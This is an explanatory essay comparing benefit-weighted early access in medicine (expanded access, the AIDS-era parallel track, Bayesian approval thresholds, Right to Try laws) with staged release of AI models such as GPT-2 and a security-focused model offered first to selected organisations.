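# Benefit-weighted early access in medicine and in AI deployment

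## What it means to give access first to those who gain most

Benefit-weighted early access means releasing a risky or unproven product first to those likely to gain most from it. Medicine has the longest experience with it. Regulators let people with serious illnesses and few alternatives take drugs that are still being tested, and ask the manufacturers for better evidence later. More recently, some AI developers have begun releasing systems in stages, and in a few cases they chose the first users based on the good they could do with the system.

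Two cases from the spring of 2026 show the practice, one in medicine and one in AI. On April 28, Revolution Medicines asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for expanded access, which would let it supply the unapproved drug daraxonrasib outside a trial to people with advanced pancreatic cancer. The FDA agreed two days later. CU Anschutz's *Expanded Access Program to Treat Patients with Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, a notice from a Colorado medical campus, limits the offer to patients with no comparable or satisfactory approved therapy, such as those who got worse on the approved drugs or could not tolerate them.

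At about the same time, a Linux Foundation project offered Daniel Stenberg access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic, its developer, was withholding from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he signed a contract, waited for weeks, and finally accepted a scan that someone else ran for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team concluded that only one was a real vulnerability, and that its severity was low.

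If the drug harms a cancer patient, most of the harm falls on the person who hoped to gain from it. Stenberg ran almost no risk by accepting, but if the model had reached an attacker, the losses would have fallen on people who had never heard of it. This is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither use the product nor agreed to its risks. The benefit is also shared more widely, because a repaired flaw in curl protects everyone who runs curl. And while a patient has to take the drug to benefit from it, Stenberg got his repair without ever using the model. By the autumn curl had joined a service, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, under which Anthropic scans open-source code on its own machines and sends the maintainers what it finds.

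### Three ways to choose the first users

Anyone who releases a product gradually has to decide who comes first, and there are at least three defensible rules.

One rule for deciding who gets access first is to begin where failure would do the least damage. Most drug testing starts this way. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991) describes the usual first trial as a short study in up to 50 healthy volunteers. Another rule is to begin with the people the provider trusts most, after checking who they are and what they want the product for. AI developers call this trusted access. The third rule, and the subject of this section, is to begin with the people who stand to benefit most.

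Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws and can admit one outside user this month. A university teacher wants to run it on practice programs sealed off from the internet. A large security company has vetted staff, locked-down machines and a long record with dangerous tools, but it also has a dozen scanners that already do much of the same work. A volunteer works alone to maintain code that runs inside hospital equipment and has never been audited. The developer would admit the teacher under the lowest-risk rule, the company under the trust rule, and the volunteer under the benefit rule, even though the volunteer's laptop may well be the easiest of the three users' machines to break into.

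Medical researchers switch between these rules. When a drug is very toxic, or when they have cut short the animal studies, they skip healthy volunteers and start with patients. Nichols explains that the danger may be too great to justify exposing someone who has no chance of benefiting. The case for starting with patients therefore gets stronger as the drug gets more hazardous.

Benefit is also easy to confuse with importance. A user gains the difference between the new product and the best one they already have. Few programs matter more than curl, but other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes to it over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had little left to find. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. One heavily audited program is a poor test of that conclusion, as he partly concedes, and he expects huge numbers of flaws to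 be found in projects that have never had an AI scan. Some neglected library would probably have been a better first choice than curl.

### How medicine learns whether a drug works

Ranking people by expected benefit requires knowing something about what the product does. For drugs, that knowledge comes from three phases of human trials. Phase 1 looks for a tolerable dose. Phase 2 begins to measure whether the drug helps, and in Nichols's account of practice around 1990 it took 100 to 300 patients and two years or more. Phase 3 takes several hundred to several thousand patients and about three years, and detects some of the less common side effects.

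Most drug candidates fail during clinical testing. According to Levi's *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (1991), about 29 percent of drugs fail in phase 1, another 39 percent in phase 2, and 3 to 5 percent in phase 3. If those are all shares of the drugs that enter testing, then 39 of every 71 drugs that survive phase 1 fail in phase 2, so a drug taken straight after phase 1 is more likely than not to fail its next test.

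The later phases rely mainly on randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign patients either to the new drug or to a control group, which receives standard treatment or a placebo, an inert substance. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in outcomes suggests the drug caused it. A trial can detect a large effect quickly, as in the 1986 trial of zidovudine (AZT), the first drug licensed against HIV. The trial stopped after an independent monitoring board found that 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT.

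Trials also differ in what they measure. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers can usually observe a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, sooner, and they expect it to predict the clinical endpoint. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) stress in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that a good surrogate has to predict how the clinical endpoint changes after treatment, not just correlate with it. Lower LDL cholesterol meets that standard for cardiovascular disease, but the distance a patient can walk in six minutes, which companies use in trials for several rare diseases, has not been shown to meet it.

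Daraxonrasib improved both the surrogate measure, delayed progression, and the clinical endpoint, survival. Patients went about 7.2 months before their cancer progressed, against about 3.5 months on chemotherapy, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* (2026). Median survival was 13.2 months, against 6.7 months on chemotherapy, as OncLive's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026) reported when the drug was approved in August. In April the drug was still unapproved, but it had already undergone substantial testing, and its maker was preparing to apply for a licence.

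Regulators combine such findings in a benefit-risk judgement, which weighs a drug's likely good against its likely harm for a particular group of patients. They also consider unmet need, meaning a serious condition with no adequate treatment, because it changes what patients face if they go without the drug. Evidence about benefits and harms continues to emerge after approval, once people are using a product. This post-market evidence can concern something as basic as the right dose. Two years after AZT reached the market, a randomised trial found that patients did as well on 600 milligrams a day as on the recommended 1,200, and that the lower dose would have spared some of them the side effects.

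### The AIDS crisis and the American rules

Access to unapproved drugs predates the AIDS epidemic. From 1962 until the early 1980s, an American doctor with a desperate patient would telephone the FDA, and a medical officer would grant or refuse permission. According to Nichols, permission required a willing manufacturer, a willing doctor, a consenting patient, and some reason to think the drug was neither fraudulent nor poisonous. The system was quick, but it favoured patients whose doctors knew which drugs were under study, and it could not have handled thousands of requests for the same drug.

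In May 1987 the FDA issued formal treatment-use rules that allowed companies to supply experimental drugs to people with serious or life-threatening conditions and no satisfactory alternative. Controlled trials had to be under way or complete, and the evidence had to show that the drug "may be effective". AIDS activists soon complained that the agency interpreted this standard too strictly. They argued that the rules mostly covered the period between the end of trials and formal approval, when the drug's effectiveness was already nearly proven.

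In April 1988, the activist group ACT UP took a different proposal to government scientists. From the start of phase 2, a drug would be available on a "parallel track" to people who could not join its trials and had no other treatment. Activists also wanted a say in the research, and *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* demanded full voting seats for the AIDS community on every body that set priorities or reviewed protocols. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's main AIDS research institute, at first held the usual scientific view that wider access would drain the trials of volunteers. By Levi's account, Fauci changed his mind because a parallel track open only to people shut out of the trials need not compete with them, and because patients who had other ways to get a drug might follow a trial's rules more faithfully. He endorsed the idea in June 1989 without warning his colleagues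 at the FDA.

The test case was dideoxyinosine, or ddI, which had just completed phase 1. The FDA and the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, wanted a narrow release, while activists wanted the drug open to anyone prepared to take an informed risk. At a meeting in New York that July, they agreed to limit access to people with "no other options", then argued for the rest of the summer over what the phrase meant. The programme announced on September 28 combined three phase 2 trials, for 2,600 patients, with early access for people who could not join a trial and who either could not tolerate AZT or were not being helped by it. More than 21,000 people had received ddI through early access by 1991, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*.

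Within six months, newspapers reported that patients in the access programme died at a much higher rate than patients in the trials. The FDA, the company and patient advocates replied that the access patients had been sicker to begin with. That was very likely true, since the programme admitted them because they had run out of options, but without a randomised control group nobody could tell how much of the gap it explained.

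The FDA approved the HIV drug ddI in October 1991 based on a surrogate endpoint, the count of CD4 cells, which are the immune cells that HIV destroys. The count rose slightly in patients who took ddI and kept falling in patients on AZT. As Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20 Part II* points out, the FDA made this decision before the trial's final results could show whether the rise meant better health. The agency's accelerated approval rule of December 11, 1992 made the approach general. It allowed a drug for a serious condition onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, but it required further trials afterwards and let the FDA withdraw the drug if they failed. The formal parallel track, adopted that April, mattered much less, as only one drug had gone through it by 1998.

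Some of the people who had fought for faster access later regretted part of the arrangement. ddI turned out to have a modest benefit and, in rare cases, caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* argues that one much larger trial would have removed the need for a parallel track and answered the question in six months instead of three years. "We were naive," Spencer Cox of the same group says in Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. It is striking that activists reached this view, but they did so in hindsight, and it assumes that thousands of very ill people would have accepted random assignment.

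### Staged release in AI

AI developers began releasing models gradually because they feared misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted time to study each version before publishing the next.

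OpenAI's monitoring of public forums found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. It also acknowledged that secrecy would not last long, since others could reproduce the model from its published description. At each stage, the whole public got the same version at the same time. The exceptions were four research partners, who signed agreements or used a secure interface to study misuse, detection, bias and readers' reactions. OpenAI wanted them for what they could find out, not because they needed the model more than others did.

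*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as releasing a system gradually over a set period and using the time between stages to reduce risk. It also gives an example of staged release failing. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone run the model, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

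The term "staged release" has taken on a looser meaning because many developers now keep their weights private. The online essay *Staged release* notes that it can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with fewer users, or starting with fewer functions. The essay is sceptical of the practice on the grounds that new models seldom go far beyond existing ones, but it makes an exception for the point at which modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's description of Mythos in *Project Glasswing* (2026) is close to that exception. The company started with roughly 50 organisations, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists phased access among the safety measures a developer must consider, beginning with registered users and widening after successful monitoring, according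 to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *EU's General Purpose AI Code*.

A staged release schedule doesn't settle who gets access first, and so far the developer has usually decided. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board", partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after publishing unflattering findings. Drug regulators already make similar decisions, considering how ill the patient is, what else is available, how good the evidence is and what the company will prove later. It is unclear whether regulators could use the same criteria to choose the right first users for a powerful AI system, because the people it might hurt are often not the ones who asked for it.

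## How much risk a greater need can justify

A person who will probably die within the year can reasonably take a drug that a person with a mild complaint should refuse, even if both have read the same evidence. Let p be the probability that the drug works, B the benefit to the patient if it does, and H the harm if it does not, with both compared to the best care the patient could get otherwise. On average, access is worth having when

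pB > (1 − p)H

In an example with illustrative numbers, a drug has a 30 percent chance of working. If it fails, its side effects shorten each user's life by 0.3 years. If it works, severely ill patients live two years longer. Their expected gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years and their expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 years, for a net gain of 0.39 years each. Mildly ill patients would gain only 0.1 years from a working drug, so their expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 years. Their expected loss is the same 0.21 years, for a net loss of 0.18 years each.

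The rule also gives the level of confidence each group needs. Expected benefit exceeds expected harm when p is greater than H / (B + H), which is 13 percent for the severe group and 75 percent for the mild one. Severe illness therefore greatly lowers the standard of evidence but does not remove it. If the drug had only a 10 percent chance of working, its expected harm would exceed its expected benefit even for the severely ill.

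### The value of finding out

The 30 percent in this example is uncertainty about the drug itself. The drug works either for everyone or for no one, and a good trial could settle which, so the trial is valuable to people outside it.

Suppose 1,000 severely ill patients get early access, for an expected gain of 390 life years, but this delays the trial by a year, perhaps because fewer people volunteer. Suppose 3,000 other people take the drug during that year. The delay harms them only if the drug doesn't work, in which case an earlier result would have saved each of them 0.3 years of life. If the chance of that is 0.7, the expected loss from the delay is 0.7 × 0.3 × 3,000 = 630 life years. Early access therefore leaves patients as a whole an expected 240 life years worse off, even though each of the 1,000 was right to want it.

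These figures are also illustrative, and the result depends on how long early access delays the trial. If the loss from delay builds up evenly over the year, early access breaks even at a delay of a little over seven months. If early access doesn't slow the trial at all, the whole 390 is gain. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who never take the drug, which would need a separate term.

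### Setting the bar by disease

A regulator has to apply the same reasoning to everyone with a disease. It can err by approving a drug that doesn't work (a false approval, or Type I error) or by rejecting one that does (a false rejection, or Type II error). A trial's significance level is the chance that a useless drug will pass, and researchers conventionally set it at 2.5 percent. Its power is the chance that a drug of a given effectiveness will pass, and researchers usually aim for about 80 percent.

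In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what the significance level would be if it depended on how much each mistake harms patients. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which here assigns each outcome a probability and an amount of harm to patients' health, and finds the decision with the lowest expected harm.

The working paper behind that article, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method in full. It assumes that each new drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and that the side effects of a drug that doesn't work do each patient 0.07 units of harm, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). It treats the harm of rejecting a working drug as equal to the severity of the disease. The paper calculates severity from 2010 American data by adding deaths to years lived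 with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

In this model, trials also cause harm. Participants may suffer the side effects of a useless drug, and if the drug works, each extra participant delays it for everybody. For each patient added to each arm of the trial, Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from delay at 0.004 percent of the harm from rejecting an effective drug. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per arm therefore does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting the drug.

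| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

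A 2019 article co-written by Montazerhodjat and Lo puts the optimal false-positive rate for drug trials at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, the usual 2.5 percent is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

The pass mark comes from a short formula. A trial produces a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and some higher number, d, for a working one. With even prior odds, the best pass mark is

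d/2 − ln(severity / side-effect cost) / d

For pancreatic cancer, d is about 2.83, so the pass mark is roughly 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. The formula is the patient's rule with p updated by the trial result, so a drug passes when p × severity exceeds (1 − p) × 0.07. By the end of its trial, a prostate cancer drug needs a 58 percent chance of working, compared with 9 percent for a pancreatic cancer drug.

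A pancreatic cancer drug starts with a 50 percent chance of working, so that last figure means one that only just passes had a trial score more typical of a useless drug than of a working one. The model still approves the drug because it weights missing a working drug ten times as heavily as approving a useless one.

How much to trust the result depends on its inputs. Assuming that side effects do the same harm for every disease is crude, since cancer drugs are often far more toxic than most medicines. The starting probability also matters a great deal. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raise it from 50 to 60 percent, the best significance level for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so a useless drug becomes more likely to pass than to fail.

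Other models give very different numbers. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent* describes one by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long, which weighs 14 features of a disease and its market, including how many rival drugs are in development. Its recommended figures are 6.3 percent for HIV, 4.6 percent for breast cancer and 2.3 percent for hypertension. For breast cancer, Montazerhodjat and Lo get 1.35 percent, while another Bayesian analysis, restricted to late-stage disease, gives 17.6 percent. Bravo, Corcoran and Long attribute the difference between their figure and the 17.6 percent to effects over time, such as how long an effective drug takes to displace an ineffective one already on the market. The models support a looser standard for severe diseases with few treatments, but their results differ too much for a regulator to choose a specific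 number from them.

The FDA has begun to leave room for this kind of reasoning. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the agency's draft guidance on Bayesian trials lets a company and the FDA agree, in specific contexts, on a design that isn't tied to a fixed rate of false approvals. The company still has to justify the design and show how it performs across a wide range of scenarios.

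### What a looser bar does to the drugs that arrive

The Bayesian analysis assumes that companies would test the same drugs whatever the threshold. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. A company pays for a trial and earns a profit if the drug passes. If the chance of a useless drug passing exceeds the cost of the trial divided by the profit, the company gains on average by testing drugs it expects to fail.

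In one example, a trial costs 1 unit and an approval is worth 100. One company in a hundred has a promising drug, with an 80 percent chance of working, and the rest have drugs they know are useless. When the significance level is below 1 percent, only the promising drugs enter trials, and about 3 percent of approved drugs don't work. At 1 percent, the useless drugs become worth testing too, and the share of approved drugs that don't work rises to about 93 percent.

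This is a serious problem for a threshold of 27.9 percent. If the final trials cost $50 million, as Bates and colleagues assume, any company expecting to earn more than about $180 million from approval would profit on average from testing a drug it knew to be useless. Companies would have many such drugs to test, since by one estimate Bates and colleagues cite, they abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches phase 3. The starting probability that a drug works would soon fall below 50 percent.

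Bates and colleagues do think the FDA's present standard is too strict for a drug that would earn $1 billion to $10 billion, though. The FDA usually wants two successful trials, which a useless drug has about a 0.06 percent chance of passing. They would let that chance rise to a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the profit, which should keep useless drugs below 25 percent of approvals. They concede that their model leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage companies from testing drugs they doubt will work.

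### The case for letting dying patients decide

For somebody with a terminal illness, the ordinary route to a new drug is usually too slow. *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* puts the average time from first human tests to approval at more than seven years. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that the system is too cautious because injuries from bad drugs cause scandals, while the deaths of patients waiting for good ones go unnoticed. Pearce also objects on grounds of autonomy that ethics board members, who do not have the disease, decide what risk is acceptable for people who will die if a trial starts late.

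Pearce proposes letting terminally ill patients set their own threshold for joining experimental research. The board's role would be to make sure they are properly informed. Trial data would be public in real time, and independent monitors could still stop a dangerous trial.

The evidence that delay leads to deaths is fairly good, but much of it has little to do with how much proof a drug should need before approval. Pearce cites an estimate that Europeans lost more than 30,000 life years through late access to two cancer drugs, ipilimumab and abiraterone. Part of that delay came from national decisions about who would pay. Pearce also cites the COVID-19 vaccines, and acknowledges that they came quickly because trials, manufacturing and purchasing ran at the same time. That is a good reason to cut waiting time, but it has little bearing on whether to accept weaker results. Pearce writes that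 thousands die for lack of good drugs for every life saved by keeping out bad ones, but gives no calculation to support that ratio.

### Overestimated benefit

The reliability of the patient's rule depends on how accurately the patient estimates p. Hordijk, Vermeulen and Bunnik (2022), in *The 'false hope' argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs*, report that about 90 percent of drugs entering phase 1 never reach the market. In early trials, about 5 percent of patients respond to the treatment and about 0.5 percent die from its toxic effects. In the illustrative example, a severely ill patient who believed the drug had a 50 percent chance of working would expect to gain 0.85 years. If the real chance was 10 percent, the expected result would be a loss of 0.07 years.

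The odds are usually better than that by the time a drug becomes available outside trials. Companies mostly offer expanded access from late phase 2 onwards, and 76 percent of the drugs in registered American programmes later won approval. A particular patient's chance of benefiting can be lower, since an approved cancer drug may help only a minority of those who take it.

Hordijk and colleagues argue that hope is false when it rests on a mistaken belief or aims at something impossible, so a patient who understands that the odds are one in twenty does not have false hope. They also reject the idea that dying patients have nothing to lose. A person with six months left who loses 0.3 years to side effects has lost more than half of their remaining time, some of which might have gone to saying goodbye. Palliative care can still follow a failed treatment, as they point out, but only if the patient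 lives long enough to receive it.

### Consent under desperation

Some patients who agree to join a trial have the therapeutic misconception, which *More than one and less than many* describes as a "failure to appreciate the difference between research and treatment". A doctor treating a patient picks the drug and dose that seem best for that person. In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned at random, and the protocol may include extra tests whose main purpose is to inform other people's care. A patient with the misconception may believe that the researchers chose every part of the trial for the patient's own good.

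Patients can also understand that they are in an experiment and still misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls this therapeutic misestimation, a term from Horng and Grady. They hold that therapeutic misconception, or mistaking research for treatment, is always an ethical problem, while the seriousness of a misestimation depends on its size and on the person. For example, underrating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips is a much worse mistake for a professional violinist than for most patients. In expanded access the doctor does intend the drug as treatment, so misestimation is probably the greater danger there.

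Both errors are common. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a review of 20 years of literature, cites a survey in which more than 70 percent of participants agreed with a statement indicating the misconception. In another survey, 55.9 percent of 170 participants said their doctors had offered them no alternative to a trial. These figures come from one country and partly reflect poor disclosure, which hospitals can fix. Pearce points to a Cochrane review, or systematic summary of research, that found simpler forms and structured discussions generally improve understanding.

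But better consent forms can't give a patient more options. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, on brain implants as a last resort for severe anorexia, warns that a lack of alternatives may constrain consent even when the patient is informed and nobody has pressured them. Hordijk and colleagues add that serious illness can weaken reasoning, and that fear may make patients too optimistic. This complicates the decision rule, because an illness severe enough to justify a risky treatment may also make the patient worse at judging the risk.

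Pearce replies to this objection that if a terminal diagnosis disqualified people from choosing an experimental drug, it would also disqualify them from choosing a hospice or refusing further treatment, and the law lets them do both. This answers the claim that dying patients can't consent at all, but it gives less support for a right to the drug. Refusing treatment only requires others to leave the patient alone, whereas getting an unapproved drug requires somebody to supply it and somebody to describe it honestly.

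Desperation does not by itself make an offer coercive. A researcher who offers a trial place to someone with no other treatment adds an option without removing any. In *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, Steel and Wendler (2022) note that nearly all voluntary agreements come with conditions. Researchers may require scans and clinic visits even when patients have no other treatment option, but they may not require patients to wash the researchers' cars. Steel and Wendler judge a condition by whether it serves the ethical aims of research, which include its value to society.

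### What dying patients owe to later ones

Robert Steel has also objected that Pearce's proposal affects people who are not party to the bargain, because early access can delay reliable data and leave others to cover the costs. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) answers that patients should get experimental drugs inside trials, with flexible designs and public data, and that companies could bear the early costs. This meets much of the objection but gives patients less freedom, since those in a randomised trial may be assigned to the control group. Pearce accepts this because some chance of getting the drug is better than none.

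Pearce can hardly avoid this concession, because the original article criticises the philosopher Hans Jonas for putting the protection of research participants above the good of everyone waiting for a cure. Anyone who counts the people waiting must also count them when early access slows the trial, as with the 3,000 in the illustrative example.

Steel and Wendler's account suggests a way to reduce what those people lose from early access. If researchers may attach conditions that serve future patients, they can ask everyone who receives a drug early to report side effects, attend follow-up visits and let others use the results. They can also reserve early access for people who cannot join the trial, the limit that helped persuade Fauci to support the parallel track in 1989. In the illustrative example, conditions that cut the delay from a year to three months would reduce the loss from 630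 life years to about 158, and early access would then be worth having.

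## Treatment before approval: expanded access and Right to Try

American expanded access already imposes most of these conditions. Patients who can join a trial of the drug generally must do that instead, and doctors and companies must report what happens to patients who receive the drug through expanded access. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) sets out the process.

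### From the doctor's request to the first dose

A request usually starts with a doctor whose patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease. The patient need not be dying, since a disease counts as serious if it persists or recurs and substantially affects daily life. The doctor must judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk to the patient than the disease does. This judgment leaves out the chance that the drug will work, which the FDA considers later. The patient must also have no satisfactory alternative and no way into a trial. Some patients don't meet a trial's entry criteria, and others live too far from the nearest site.

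The doctor then asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, it normally provides a letter of authorisation, which lets the FDA consult the company's confidential file on the drug's manufacture and toxicology. Without the letter, the doctor would have to supply that information, and few could.

The form for a single patient takes about 45 minutes. The FDA must find that the potential benefit justifies the risk, and that treating this patient will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. Its reviewers may know of side effects that the doctor does not, but confidentiality usually prevents them from sharing the details. They can also allow one patient and later refuse another with the same disease, for instance because the second has a different type of tumour or could join a trial that the first could not reach.

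Treatment can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the request, or earlier if the agency agrees, and it usually begins much earlier. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency took a median of four days to process non-emergency requests, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). In an emergency, the doctor can make the request by phone, start treatment as soon as the FDA agrees, and send the paperwork within 15 working days.

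An institutional review board, the committee that protects people in medical research, normally must approve the treatment too. For a single patient, the FDA lets the board's chair or another designated member decide without a full meeting. In an emergency, the doctor can treat the patient first and tell the board within five working days.

The patient must give informed consent. The consent form can describe the treatment as research, or it can state that the main purpose is treatment but that the drug is experimental and the FDA has not found it safe or effective. The second wording is probably better because it describes the doctor's aim accurately without making the drug sound proven.

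Once treatment starts, the sponsor of the request, often the doctor, must promptly report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The sponsor also sends the FDA a summary of the results when a single patient's treatment ends, and an annual report if the treatment lasts a year or more. Permission usually covers one course of treatment, although the FDA can allow longer use for a chronic disease.

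### Three sizes of programme

Expanded access can cover one patient, an intermediate-size group or a large population, and the FDA asks for more evidence as the number grows. An intermediate-size programme needs enough safety evidence to justify a trial with about as many patients, along with early clinical signs that the drug works or at least a plausible biological effect. A company can open a large treatment programme only while running a controlled trial meant to support approval, or after it has finished its trials and is actively seeking approval. Both kinds of group programme need approval from a full ethics board.

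Large programmes get more scrutiny partly because they can draw more volunteers away from trials. The FDA can ask the company for its research timetable and suspend the programme if trial recruitment suffers. In a rare disease, even a series of single-patient requests can hurt recruitment, so the agency generally wants controlled trials to start before anyone gets the drug outside them.

The table adds up the drug and biological product requests for the 2023 fiscal year in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

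| Type of request | Received | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient, non-emergency | 1,549 | 1,521 | 98.2% |
| Single patient, emergency | 793 | 793 | 100% |
| Intermediate-size group | 41 | 35 | 85.4% |
| Large treatment programme | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |
| All | 2,398 | 2,362 | 98.5% |

These figures count requests, not patients, and one large programme can treat thousands of people, as the ddI programme did. Non-emergency requests for individual patients rose by a fifth between 2019 and 2023, from 1,291 to 1,549.

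The FDA's review matters despite the high approval rate. Alison Bateman-House, who studies access to unapproved drugs at New York University, points out that the agency can use confidential results from other patients to demand changes to a treatment plan before allowing it. The rate also does not show whether most patients who want a drug get it. Critics quoted in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* argue that barriers keep vast numbers of people from making a request, and the FDA does not count patients whom a company has already turned down.

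### What Right to Try removed

Starting in 2014, 41 states passed laws intended to let dying patients bypass the FDA. The federal Right to Try Act followed in 2018. It covers people with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial, and it applies to drugs that have completed phase 1. Under the Act, the FDA does not have to decide whether the risk is reasonable, and an ethics board does not have to approve the treatment. Treatment requires only a doctor, the patient's consent and a company willing to provide the drug.

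The FDA had allowed 7,110 of 7,176 single-patient requests in fiscal years 2010 to 2015, so the Right to Try Act removed a step at which fewer than 1% of requests failed. The Act did nothing to make companies supply their drugs or insurers pay for them, which is why Pearce, who wants much wider access, calls it largely inoperative.

FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies that supply a drug under the Act to report each year how many doses they provided, how many patients they treated and for what uses. When the agency proposed the rule, critics objected that companies would not have to actively monitor serious side effects, according to Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*.

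The public sees much less than the companies report. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* gives only the number of drugs: 12 from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Pearce says a handful of patients use the Act each year and cites the FDA's reports, but the published drug counts cannot confirm this, since one drug might go to one patient or to fifty.

There is even less support for President Trump's claim that the Act has saved "thousands of lives". When FactCheck.org asked for patient numbers, the White House supplied none and the FDA did not reply. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only a handful of reported cases. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 percent had tried to use expanded access and 14 percent had tried to use Right to Try.

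Large companies have little reason to use Right to Try. They will need the FDA's approval to sell the drug later, so, as Bateman-House observes, they gain nothing by avoiding the agency first. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have both said they want the FDA involved. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes Right to Try, arguing that it removes protections for patients without improving their access.

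Jeffrey Singer, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute who backed the Act, now says it failed. Cato's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* describes the Act's record as "far thinner than the rhetoric". Singer still credits the movement with publicising expanded access and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. The publicity may well have helped, since requests have risen. But the FDA introduced its short form in June 2016, two years before the federal Act, so any credit for the simpler form belongs to the earlier campaign in the states.

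### States that go further

Supporters have responded by widening the laws. Arizona's 2022 statute lets doctors request a treatment that a manufacturer makes for one patient based on that patient's genes, and it shields doctors and manufacturers who act in good faith from liability, according to Triage Cancer's *Right to Try State Laws*. By May 2026, 18 states had laws of this kind, according to the Goldwater Institute's *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group, wrote the model legislation for both generations of Right to Try.

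The case for these laws is that a treatment made for one person cannot go through ordinary trials. Lopez (2026), in *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments*, adds that 95 percent of more than 7,000 rare diseases have no approved treatment. The model law covers severely debilitating diseases as well as life-threatening ones, and still requires informed consent and institutional review. Lopez's main example is Keira Riley, whose family took her abroad for a gene therapy against a fatal brain disease. She is now six and thriving. Her case strongly supports faster access, but it supports this law less clearly, since Lopez describes the therapy as designed for "children like Keira", a group that researchers could study.

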